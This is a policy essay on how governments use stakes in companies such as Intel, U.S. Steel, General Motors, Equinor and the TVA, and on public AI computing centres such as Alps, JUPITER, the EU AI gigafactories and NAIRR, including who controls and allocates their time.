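A laboratory that became part of the government would also lose rights. The Pentagon had wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use Anthropic's model, Claude. In its 2026 lawsuit over the Pentagon's retaliation, Anthropic claimed a constitutional right to express its views on the limits of its AI, according to Reason (2026). Özden (2026) also argues, in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, that the company's training process expresses values, so the government may not force it to build a model with different ones. In August a federal court in California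 ruled that one of the government's measures was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel measure, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The First Amendment protects private speakers against the government, so a laboratory that was itself part of the government could make neither argument. A company with a passive public shareholder could still sue, so the trade group NetChoice goes too far when it claims that any forced government stake in a laboratory compromises the First Amendment. Suing might be harder for a company with public directors on half of its board. Those directors could vote against bringing the case, and after *Slaughter* the president the company wanted to sue could probably dismiss the commissioners who had chosen them.

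## What governments have done with the shares they held

Since January 2025 the United States government has taken stakes in dozens of companies, including Intel, one of the few firms that can manufacture advanced processors. It once owned most of General Motors, and it still owns all of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which now supplies electricity to data centres. Norway's state owns two-thirds of an oil company and, through its oil fund, a small part of most large technology companies. These holdings gave the two governments very different powers, and the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much the government changed the company.

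### Intel, where the government votes with the board

The government acquired its Intel shares mainly by converting subsidies. It had already promised Intel grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. In August 2025 it agreed to release $5.7 billion of those grants, plus $3.2 billion for a programme that makes secure chips for the military. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares to the Department of Commerce, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). The 9.9 per cent stake made the government Intel's largest single shareholder, as Klaassen (2026) notes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

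The government's Intel shares are ordinary voting shares, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC a few days earlier that they would carry no votes, according to Value the Markets' *Trump says Intel agreed to give US a stake in its company*. But the department gave up most of its freedom to use the votes. It must vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against any that the board does not recommend. It may vote as it likes on a proposal that would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with the agreement, or damage Intel's relationship with the government, and it never has to vote in a way that breaks the law. Intel (2025) described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information.

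The arrangement strengthens the board against other shareholders. Suppose some investors want to defeat a director, and 70 per cent of the shares not held by the government are voted. The government's 9.9 per cent automatically goes to the director, so the opponents need about 58 per cent of the other votes instead of just over half. A letter to the department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, objected for this reason that the deal would embolden the board rather than restrain it.

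Congress could probably change this without Intel's consent. Commerce can amend the agreement on its own to comply with new federal law, so a statute telling the department to vote independently, or as some public body directs, would override its promise to support the board. Until then, the shares give citizens no more say over Intel than they had before.

The agreement gives the government more leverage over whether Intel sells control of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for Intel and other companies. The Commerce Department also received warrants, which let it buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in the foundry business falls below 51 per cent. The government's shares were worth about $41 billion in late October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese report that relays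 the Wall Street Journal. That implies a price of about $95 a share, at which the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth nearly $23 billion, a loss of some $18 billion for the other shareholders. Intel may still sell control, but it would need a very good offer. When the deal was signed and Intel traded at about $25, the same loss would have been a little over $1 billion.

The government's shares give it a financial stake but no say in the company's decisions. On paper they are worth more than four times what it put in. It can now start selling them, but only through offerings that banks spread among many investors, so it cannot sell the whole block to one buyer.

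The president also influenced Intel before the government owned any of its shares. On 7 August 2025 Donald Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met him a few days later, kept his job and agreed to the share deal within the month. Intel warned its investors that the government's powers over laws and regulations, on top of its shareholding, might limit the company's future transactions. Intel would have had little reason to give this warning about a 9.9 per cent shareholder without those powers.

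### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The U.S. government has no right to U.S. Steel's profits, but it has changed what the company does. In June 2025 the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. Because the president could have blocked the purchase on national security grounds, his administration was able to set conditions, including a golden share.

The share lets its holder appoint one director. The company also needs the holder's written consent before it cuts its promised investment, moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfers production or jobs abroad, buys certain competitors, or closes or idles some of its American plants. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the charter clause that makes any such act without consent void from the start.

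The company's charter names a politician, which is unusual. While Trump is president, the consent it requires must come from him or someone he designates. Under any other president, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, as Spotlight PA (2025) reported. The White House replied that the share belongs to whoever is president, which does not match the clause's wording. In a letter to the company, Trump wrote that he holds the share and named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to use its consent powers. He also used the letter to appoint David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director.

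The first test came within three months, in early September 2025, when U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City Works, a plant in southern Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there in November. The decision affected nearly 800 jobs, although the company promised to keep paying wages. Lutnick then phoned the chief executive, Dave Burritt, to say that Trump would use the golden share, according to a Wall Street Journal source cited by CBT News. The company withdrew the plan about two weeks after announcing it. The threat was enough, as the White House confirmed in a statement carried by TTNews (2025), although *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) presents the episode as a use of the share.

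The takeover terms already required the Granite City plant to keep operating until 2027, and the union argued that the closure violated them. A court might therefore have reached the same result, though probably after the plant had stopped. The golden share mostly made intervention faster and gave the decision to an official who wanted to stop the closure.

The share let the government keep the plant open but not make the company produce more steel there. In December 2025 U.S. Steel began to restart one of Granite City's two blast furnaces. By March 2026 the furnace was making steel again, and the company had hired about 400 people to run it. U.S. Steel (2026) attributed the restart to customer demand. There is no way to know whether the company would have reopened a closed plant to meet that demand. If it would have, the veto spared workers a few months without work rather than saving their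 jobs.

Citizens had some influence here. Nikki Budzinski, the local member of Congress, said the company reversed course after "we put the pressure on". But the workers and their union had no right to demand that anyone use the share. They had to persuade one man, and rescuing the steel plant suited his politics. Workers in a place he cared less about might have got a different answer under the same charter.

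### Forty-one companies and no official list

Matt Bruenig counted federal stakes in 29 companies, totalling about $27 billion, in June 2026. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, listed 37 deals worth $27.6 billion by the end of July, most of them made by the Commerce Department. The October report of the Journal's figures gives 43 deals and about $30 billion. The Intel shares alone were then worth more than the government had put into the whole portfolio. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) counted 41 companies as of 1 December and also covered a report that Trump had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia.

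These totals vary because the trackers count different things as stakes. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes warrants that the government has not used, pending deals and the U.S. Steel golden share. It leaves out investments by the government's development bank, which Congress authorised in 2018 to buy minority stakes. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that no agency publishes an official list. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) found that the stakes appeared in no budget document and had no watchdog.

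This secrecy makes it very hard for citizens to hold anyone responsible. A voter who wanted to know how the government had used its shares in one of these companies would first have to find out which department held them and on what terms. The Wealth Fund Act has gaps, but it would at least require the Commission to publish its votes every quarter.

Klaassen calls the stakes bids for control without an exit strategy. The lack of an exit strategy seems right, but "bids for control" does not fit Intel, where the government promised away its votes. The phrase may fit some of the other deals better. According to the October report, many deals came with loans, supply agreements or other special arrangements, and nobody has fully tested the legal authority for some of them. One deal gave the government 35 per cent of a company that is competing for Venezuelan oil business. A lender or a large customer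 can influence a company without voting, so the government's influence in these deals may not come from its shares at all.

### General Motors, 2009 to 2013

When General Motors, the largest American carmaker, went bankrupt in June 2009, the government put in nearly $50 billion and received about 61 per cent of the reorganised company. President Barack Obama said he had no interest in running it. His administration promised to vote only on directors and major events such as a merger, leave daily business to managers, and sell its shares as soon as practical.

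The Treasury had already used most of its power by then. In March 2009, when General Motors needed government loans to survive, officials made its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. They then chose much of the new board, including its chairman, Ed Whitacre. In December that board pushed out Wagoner's successor, apparently on its own initiative. After its early changes to the leadership, the Treasury largely kept its word.

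Individual politicians were less restrained. In June 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the rescue programme, asked the company to spare a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district, and it agreed to keep the building open for another 14 months. Frank told critics that any member of Congress would have asked, but most members did not have his oversight role.

Car dealers had more success by changing the law. General Motors planned to drop well over a thousand of them. Almost every congressional district has car dealers, and in December 2009 Congress gave those dropped by General Motors or Chrysler a right to arbitration. By March 2010 General Motors had offered to reinstate 661. The Treasury did not use its shares to save the dealers, and Congress could have passed the law even if the government had owned none.

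Some critics suspected that government ownership had made safety regulators lenient. In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, a defect it eventually linked to 124 deaths. In 2010, while the Treasury was the main shareholder, regulators had declined to open a formal investigation into the airbags. But they had also declined in 2007, two years before the rescue, so the timing alone doesn't show that ownership made them lenient.

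The US Treasury's stake in General Motors fell to about a third when the company returned to the stock market in November 2010. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, losing roughly $10 billion overall. It had invested to keep the carmaker and its suppliers in business, and by that measure many economists think the money was well spent. On public control, the case mainly shows that a majority owner can decide at the outset not to use its votes, and that nobody could compel the Treasury to use them.

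### Equinor, a majority owner that stays out

Norway's state owns 67 per cent of the energy company Equinor, known as Statoil until 2018. Norwegian law requires more than half the votes for ordinary resolutions and two-thirds to change a company's articles, so the state can pass almost any resolution alone. It can also choose all the shareholder-elected members of the corporate assembly, which appoints the board. But no minister or civil servant sits on the board, and the government says its aim as an owner is the highest possible return over time, within sustainable limits.

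Environmental groups tested this policy around 2010 by asking Statoil, at several annual meetings, to withdraw from Canada's oil sands, where extraction produces unusually high emissions. The state voted against the proposals. Statoil later sold its oil sands business after years of poor returns, in a deal it announced in December 2016.

Governments of the left and the right have kept to this policy, partly because they remember when the state owned all of Statoil. The company then had to submit its most important plans to the minister every year, and parliament debated them. In 1987 the expansion of its Mongstad refinery ran billions of kroner over budget. The minister replaced the board, and the founding chief executive left. Voters could see who was responsible and the owner acted, but Norwegian politicians concluded that they should be further from the business. The state first sold shares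 in 2001.

The Norwegian state needs its votes in Equinor less than the size of its stake suggests, because it also taxes oil companies' production profits at 78 per cent and decides which areas they may explore. These powers apply equally to Equinor's private competitors. A Norwegian who wants less drilling therefore has better reason to campaign about licences than about Equinor's annual meeting.

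Norwegian voters' chain of control is about as short as it can be in a listed company. They elect a parliament, the government depends on its support, and one minister casts two-thirds of the votes at shareholder meetings. A party that promised to use those votes differently could do so at the first meeting after winning an election.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The federal government owns all of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 and which supplies electricity to about ten million people in seven states. The government has no shares to vote. Instead, the president nominates nine part-time directors, and the Senate confirms them to staggered five-year terms. The board sets the TVA's electricity rates, whereas state regulators set rates for most private utilities.

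In August 2020 Trump dismissed the TVA's chairman and another director. He objected to a plan to outsource information technology jobs, some to firms that used foreign workers, and to the chief executive's pay of about $8 million. The TVA dropped the outsourcing within days. People's Policy Project regards this as Trump's most significant action up to then involving enterprises the government already owned. However, the chief executive kept his job, and his pay later rose. Trump could frighten the board into a quick decision, but he did not follow through on the chief executive's pay, which needed sustained attention.

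Trump dismissed three more TVA directors between March and June 2025, after Tennessee's two senators had complained that the TVA was moving too slowly on nuclear power. The board then had fewer than the five directors it needs to act, and it could make no major decisions for most of the rest of the year. Bruenig's view that a president's power over such enterprises has not amounted to much looks weaker after this, because an owner can affect a company as seriously by leaving it without a working board as by giving it orders.

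The TVA has also made at least one important decision about AI infrastructure. Its board must approve any new customer that needs more than 100 megawatts. In November 2024 it approved 150 megawatts for the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, over the objections of residents worried about pollution and strain on the grid. The public directors had the right to refuse, and xAI needed their approval. But residents could not dismiss the directors. They could speak at the TVA's public sessions or vote for the president and Senate, which voters in all fifty states choose.

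### Norway's oil fund and the technology companies

Norway's oil fund is worth about $2.1 trillion and invests in more than 7,000 companies abroad. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it under rules that generally cap the fund's holding in any company at 10 per cent of the votes. The fund owns between 1 and 2 per cent of the largest American technology companies.

A stake that small seldom wins a vote. In November 2025 the fund announced that it would oppose a pay award for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but Tesla's shareholders approved it by a wide margin. The fund had more power when it sold its shares. An independent Council on Ethics examined companies and recommended which to exclude, and Norges Bank made the final decision and published the reasons. Between 2015 and 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice, according to *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.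 By the end of 2025 it had also excluded 65 for their coal business without the council's involvement.

This system failed when it came close to the fund's largest holdings. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar because Israeli authorities were using its bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund’s ethical divestments*. The council planned to look next at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell cloud and AI services to the Israeli government.

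On 4 November parliament suspended the council's power to recommend exclusions, by 85 votes to 17 in the 169-seat chamber, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The governing Labour Party had introduced the proposal the same day, with no committee stage or public hearing, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* by the campaign group ICAN Norge. It passed with votes from the centre-right opposition, while the left-wing parties that Labour relies on to pass its budget opposed it.

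Temporary guidelines followed three days later. The council still investigates companies, but it now sends its findings privately to Norges Bank, and the public no longer sees them. The bank may question a company, vote against its directors or sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate. It may no longer exclude a company on ethical grounds, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025).

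Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg justified the pause by arguing that selling the largest companies would undermine a broad index fund that pays for about a quarter of the national budget, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reported that he feared a forced sale of as much as $230 billion in technology shares. That is high for three companies, so he seems to have assumed that the fund would have to sell all seven of the biggest American technology companies. Those seven made up just over 15 per cent of the fund's shares, and shares make up about 70 per cent of the $2.1 trillion fund, so the holdings were worth about $220 billion.

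If the fund had sold the shares at the market price, it would have received $230 billion to invest elsewhere, so the sale would have cost it only any extra growth it then missed. If the shares it sold outperformed their replacements by 5 percentage points a year, the fund would forgo about $11.5 billion a year, or 0.55 per cent of its value. That would be a serious loss, because the government normally aims to spend 3 per cent of the fund each year. If the technology companies did worse than the rest of the market, the fund would gain from the sale.

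The technology holdings may not have been in danger. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said that they had not been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). Norges Bank could also have rejected a recommendation to sell, since it made the final decision. But Stoltenberg would have had to trust the bank to take the blame for overruling the council during the Gaza war.

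American pressure makes it harder to draw a lesson about ownership from this case. Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left Party, accused the government of accommodating Trump and "tech oligarchs". Norway might have feared American retaliation even with a much smaller fund. But the finance minister cited the size of the holdings and the budget's dependence on them as separate reasons, and parliament had not stopped Norges Bank from excluding dozens of smaller companies on the council's advice. I think this is reasonable evidence that a state can become unwilling to act against companies because of what it owns in them. However, the fund's only threat was to sell its shares, and a regulator's decision would be a stronger test.

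The suspension was supposed to be temporary. On 15 October 2026 a government committee recommended that Norges Bank should normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The bank would keep publishing exclusions and the reasons for them. The government will make its own proposal after a consultation, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). On the day of the report, Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asked whether a welfare state that depends on the fund can still afford to invest ethically.

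Norwegians had more influence over this owner than Americans have over theirs. Public anger about Gaza helped bring about the Caterpillar sale. Elected members of parliament then changed the rules in a recorded vote, so voters can hold them responsible. But they did it in a single day, which gave nobody outside parliament a chance to object first.

### Two studies of public owners

Case histories miss most of what owners do, because quiet favours rarely reach the newspapers. Two studies with large samples found some of them.

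In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities that must obey the same American environmental laws. They used records from 2000 to 2011 on more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, and adjusted for other differences. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to be breaking the Clean Air Act and 20 per cent more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were 20 per cent less likely to be fined than private ones that did.

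Konisky and Teodoro's study is the closest thing to a test of Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's worry about lenient regulation, and it supports them. But Konisky and Teodoro explain the leniency differently. Public bodies find it harder to raise money for compliance, and their officials can lobby the regulator as fellow politicians. Neither reason requires a profit motive. Most of the owners were local governments, while state agencies did much of the enforcing. The study cannot show how a federal regulator would treat a company that paid dividends to the federal government, and public facilities may differ from private ones in ways the records don't capture.

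In *The Effects of Government Ownership on Bank Lending* (2004), Paola Sapienza studied Italian banks in the first half of the 1990s, when the state owned many of them and political parties divided the top jobs among themselves. She compared the interest rates that state-owned and private banks charged to companies with similar credit scores, and to the same company when it borrowed from both. State-owned banks charged 0.44 percentage points less on average, or $4,400 a year on a $1 million loan. The discount was larger in areas where the party linked to the bank's chairman was stronger.

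A cloud company could do favours in much the same way, by renting compute more cheaply to customers in districts that mattered to the people who chose its directors. This would leave no vote or veto on record. Sapienza could detect the pattern only because she had the individual loan contracts, and cloud companies keep their customer contracts confidential.

### Which powers changed decisions

| Holding | Stake | Clearest change the owner caused | Whom citizens had to persuade |
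|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | Usually 1 to 2 per cent | Sold shares, seldom changed a company | Parliament |
| Intel | 9.9 per cent | None through its votes | Congress, to change the voting rule |
| U.S. Steel | Golden share, no profits | Stopped a plant closure | The president |
| General Motors | About 61 per cent | New chief executive and board | The administration or Congress |
| Equinor | 67 per cent | None recently | The minister |
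| Tennessee Valley Authority | 100 per cent | Reversed an outsourcing plan | The president |

The U.S. government's stake in U.S. Steel was the smallest economic interest but produced one of the clearest results, while Norway's two-thirds majority produced almost none. A majority owner can replace the board, but Norwegian ministers have deliberately left that power unused for decades. The U.S. government had much less power over U.S. Steel, but its vetoes covered the decision in question and the president wanted to use them. Six holdings are too few to separate the effect of an owner's powers from that of its willingness to use them, and an owner known to be willing may get its way before any dispute becomes public.

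Timing also mattered, because the government got its strongest terms when a company needed something from it: loans for General Motors, permission for the sale of U.S. Steel, electricity in Memphis. It had similar leverage at Intel, since it was holding billions in grants, but it used that leverage to get a discount and a warrant instead of votes. A public fund that bought shares on the open market would not have this leverage.

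A golden share in an AI company would need to cover a different list of decisions. U.S. Steel announced the closure two months ahead, and hundreds of workers had reason to raise the alarm. A laboratory can start a training run or sign a customer without outsiders knowing, so a veto over those decisions would do little unless the company had to give notice first. The penalty would also have to differ, because a court can void a data centre sale made without consent, but voiding a decision to publish a model's weights would not recover the copies other people had already made.

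## Computing centres owned by the public

A government can also build its own AI infrastructure instead of taking shares in companies that already have it. Governments have run supercomputers for weather forecasting and physics for decades, and several now want to do the same for AI.

Officials use the term "public computing" for three arrangements: a public body owns a machine and employs the people who run it, owns part of a machine that a private consortium operates, or buys hours on a company's machine. Any of these can give a university researcher free computing time, but they differ in who has the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens, such as a shortage of chips.

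### Alps, JUPITER and the AI Factories

Switzerland's Alps supercomputer is wholly public. It belongs to the federal university ETH Zurich, whose national supercomputing centre in Lugano runs it. Alps has about 10,750 Nvidia processors, draws about 7 megawatts at full load and cost around 100 million Swiss francs. The centre's staff award computing time after reviewing researchers' applications. The chain from voters to the centre is long but includes no company. Voters elect parliament, parliament elects the government, and the government appoints the president of ETH Zurich, to whom the centre answers.

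In September 2025 ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that they had trained on Alps. They published the weights, the code and an account of the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at six operations per parameter per token:

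6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Apertus was trained with fewer than the 10^25 operations at which the Wealth Fund Act would start to count a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, nearly 80 times as many as were used for Apertus. Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest commercial models on performance, but they rank it far ahead on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European copyright rules.

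The European Union has larger machines, which it buys through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body it runs with the participating states. The most powerful for AI is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It cost about €500 million, including six years of operation. EuroHPC JU paid half, and the German federal and regional governments paid the rest. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put JUPITER's capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents, an industry unit based on a 2022 Nvidia processor.

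EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 AI factories and 13 "antennas". Each factory combines a supercomputer with staff who help people use it, and the antennas extend the service to other countries. Start-ups and smaller firms get the support free. EuroHPC JU's governing board sets the terms for the EU's share of the supercomputers' time. On most questions, the European Commission has half of the board's votes and the participating states have the other half.

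JUPITER is one of the world's largest public machines for AI. By mid-2025, the first Memphis data centre of xAI, a private company, already had about 200,000 chips of the H100 class or better, more than eight times JUPITER's 24,000. xAI has built more since.

The gap limits what a public machine can do even when its owner fully controls it. An H100-class chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. All of JUPITER would therefore perform about 10^19 operations a second. Repeating the training of Grok 4 would take it 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 19 months, and nobody else could use the machine in that time.

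Public computing centres normally divide their time among hundreds of teams. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the result in Europe, where publicly funded projects trained separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and other languages. The projects succeeded, but none had enough computing for a frontier model because the supply was split among so many. Newer European projects train multilingual models together. An allocation committee that has to please many applicants will find it hard to give one of them most of a machine's time.

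### Why Europe moved from owning to buying

The EU's answer to the gap is the AI gigafactory, a site with three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* set the rules in January 2026. A private consortium builds and operates each site. The EU may pay for up to 17 per cent of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match what it pays. If both pay 17 per cent, the public covers 34 per cent. The consortium pays for everything else, including the running costs.

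The regulation allows the EU to spend its money in two ways. EuroHPC JU can own its share of the equipment for at least five years. If the consortium then takes over that share, it must give the EU computing time equal to the equipment's remaining value. Alternatively, EuroHPC JU can own nothing and promise in advance to buy time. The call for tenders of July 2026 uses the advance purchase. It asks for up to seven sites:

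| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money already committed, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money, per site | €500 million | €1 billion |

A medium site would open with about as much capacity as JUPITER. At full size, all seven sites together would have at least 600,000 chips and 930 megawatts (4 × 120 + 3 × 150), under a fifth of the 5 gigawatts that Meta plans for Hyperion alone.

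Most of the money is also uncertain. The public total could reach €10 billion, with at least €20 billion more from private investors, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026). But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028 and which member states had not agreed on when the call opened.

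The public would buy a minority of each site's time. Suppose a large site's computing equipment costs €4 billion. The 17 per cent cap limits the EU to €680 million, below the €1 billion maximum, and the states match it. The regulation makes access time proportional to the contribution, so the public would get the use of roughly 34,000 of the site's 100,000 chips. On the same assumptions as before, repeating Grok 4's training on those chips would take about 14 months.

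The public buyers also could not count on getting their computing time in one block, because the tender asks the consortium to set aside a single large allocation for training a big model only "on a best-efforts basis", by mutual agreement. The tender describes the public buyers as an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose promise to pay helps the operator raise money. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) calls this "public money as guaranteed demand".

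### A veto without a share

Each gigafactory must have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium needs this body's approval before it changes the site's ownership or strategic purpose, makes major changes to its finances, moves critical equipment out of the EU, or signs up foreign customers who might threaten the EU's security. These are the powers a golden share would give, although the public would hold no share. The EU could secure them because it set its conditions before anybody had built anything.

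The body can only block decisions. It could stop a consortium from selling the site to an American company, but could not order the consortium to train a medical model, lower its prices or drop a European customer. It also monitors who uses the site, and may suggest changes if the consortium's screening of users is too weak. The regulation expressly protects the consortium's "management and operational autonomy".

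The tender defines control more broadly than company law usually does. Besides a majority of the shares, it counts special voting rights, board seats, and commercial or financial links that give one firm decisive influence over another. Under this definition, EU interests must control each consortium's coordinator. A firm with European shareholders but one dominant American customer might therefore not qualify as a coordinator.

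The same tender makes a large exception for anchor customers. An American cloud company could reserve part of a gigafactory and sell its own services from there without meeting the EU's rules on sovereignty and where data must stay, though it would still have to screen its users. A consortium has good commercial reasons to welcome such a customer, because the public pays for only about a third of the equipment and the remaining capacity has to earn money from the day the site opens.

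EuroHPC JU has not chosen any site yet. It first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. Nobody had submitted one by 22 October, and Brussels moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since companies rarely submit a complicated bid three weeks early.

The deadline for medium sites moved again on 5 November, to 4 February 2027, so that national governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Under the regulation, they should have committed the money before the call opened. EuroHPC JU had promised in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) a selection in early 2027 and operations within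 18 months, so the first site is unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

### American plans with little hardware

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US federal government's programme for giving researchers computing time. In January 2023, a task force set up by order of Congress proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. That is about $430 million a year, or 0.06 per cent of what the four largest technology companies expect to invest in 2026. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, began a pilot a year later without that money.

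The pilot has no large supercomputer of its own. It gives researchers time on existing federal supercomputers, along with donations from companies, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. It has supported several hundred projects. The foundation decides which applicants get time, and the president appoints the foundation's director with the Senate's consent. The donations help researchers who would otherwise get nothing, but the programme is a poor alternative to relying on these companies, because they can stop donating.

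California's CalCompute exists only as a plan. A state law of September 2025 provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The governor's secretary of government operations would appoint a majority of the consortium, four members from universities and laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint three labour representatives, and a Senate committee would appoint three ethicists or public-interest advocates. The consortium would dissolve after reporting, and the law doesn't specify who would allocate computing time on the cluster.

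The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts Digital Commonwealth* (2026), a bill from August by Representative Erika Uyterhoeven, is mainly about disclosure. It would not give the state any chips or data centres, though its title suggests public ownership. It would create a Massachusetts AI Trust Authority to run a voluntary certification scheme and audit AI systems that the state buys. Under its one clause on ownership, when towns share data about AI, each keeps the data from its own territory.

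Towns could also require data centres of 5 megawatts or more to report their water and electricity use, the hours they run backup generators, and whether they keep residents' data or train models on it. Operators would have to publish these reports as often as every quarter. The bill calls this "a right to visibility, not a right to veto", and states repeatedly that towns gain no new power to delay or prohibit anything.

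Under the bill, the Authority's board would have eleven voting members. The governor would appoint three, the attorney general two, the state auditor two, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers one each. The last two would come from a Community Advisory Board. Massachusetts voters elect the governor, attorney general and auditor separately, so no single official would control the board. Changing a certification standard would take eight votes.

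The Community Advisory Board would have eleven voting members. Town and city governments would nominate seven, the state's trade unions one and civil liberties groups one, and the board would choose the other two from public applications. It could open formal inquiries, demand documents, and go to court if the Authority ignored its petitions. This would give residents more ways to take part than the Wealth Fund Act's Commission does, and the Massachusetts members would serve staggered terms. But the Authority would have much less to decide, because no company would need its permission to operate. If the current legislature doesn't act before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to refile the bill.

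### Who hands out the hours

| | Size | Cost or budget | Owner | Who allocates the public's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | 10,750 chips | About 100 million francs | ETH Zurich | The supercomputing centre |
| JUPITER | 24,000 chips | About €500 million | European and German public bodies | EuroHPC JU and German centres |
| A large gigafactory | 100,000 chips, planned | Up to €1 billion from the EU, at least matched by states | A private consortium | EuroHPC JU for the EU's time, states for theirs |
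| NAIRR pilot | No large machine of its own | $2.6 billion proposed | Federal agencies and companies | National Science Foundation |
| CalCompute | Not yet designed | No money in the law | Preferably the University of California | Undecided |

Officials or scientists, rather than users, decide who gets time at the centres that already allocate it. Supporters of a commons would give that decision to the users. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she found that the lasting ones tended to have clear membership, rules that the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small.

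Computing time resembles irrigation water in that an hour one group uses is an hour another can't have. But overuse today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply, and unused hours simply disappear. Members of a computing commons would therefore have a queue to manage, not a stock to preserve. Supercomputing centres already do this with software. One widely used formula sets a group's priority in the queue at

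2^(−U/S),

where U is the group's share of recent use and S is the share the centre has assigned to it. A group that has used nothing has a priority of 1, a group that has used exactly its share has ½, and one that has used double its share has ¼. The penalty starts small and fades as old use drops out of the calculation, much as Ostrom would recommend.

The formula doesn't determine S. In an ordinary centre, a committee or the funders set it. In a commons, the users would set it, and they would have to agree on how to count votes. Suppose a cluster has 40 members, and two start-ups account for half of the use. If each member had one vote, the other 38 could vote to force the start-ups out. If votes were proportional to use, the start-ups could nearly control the cluster. Many cooperatives compromise by giving each member one vote but requiring a larger majority to change the basic shares.

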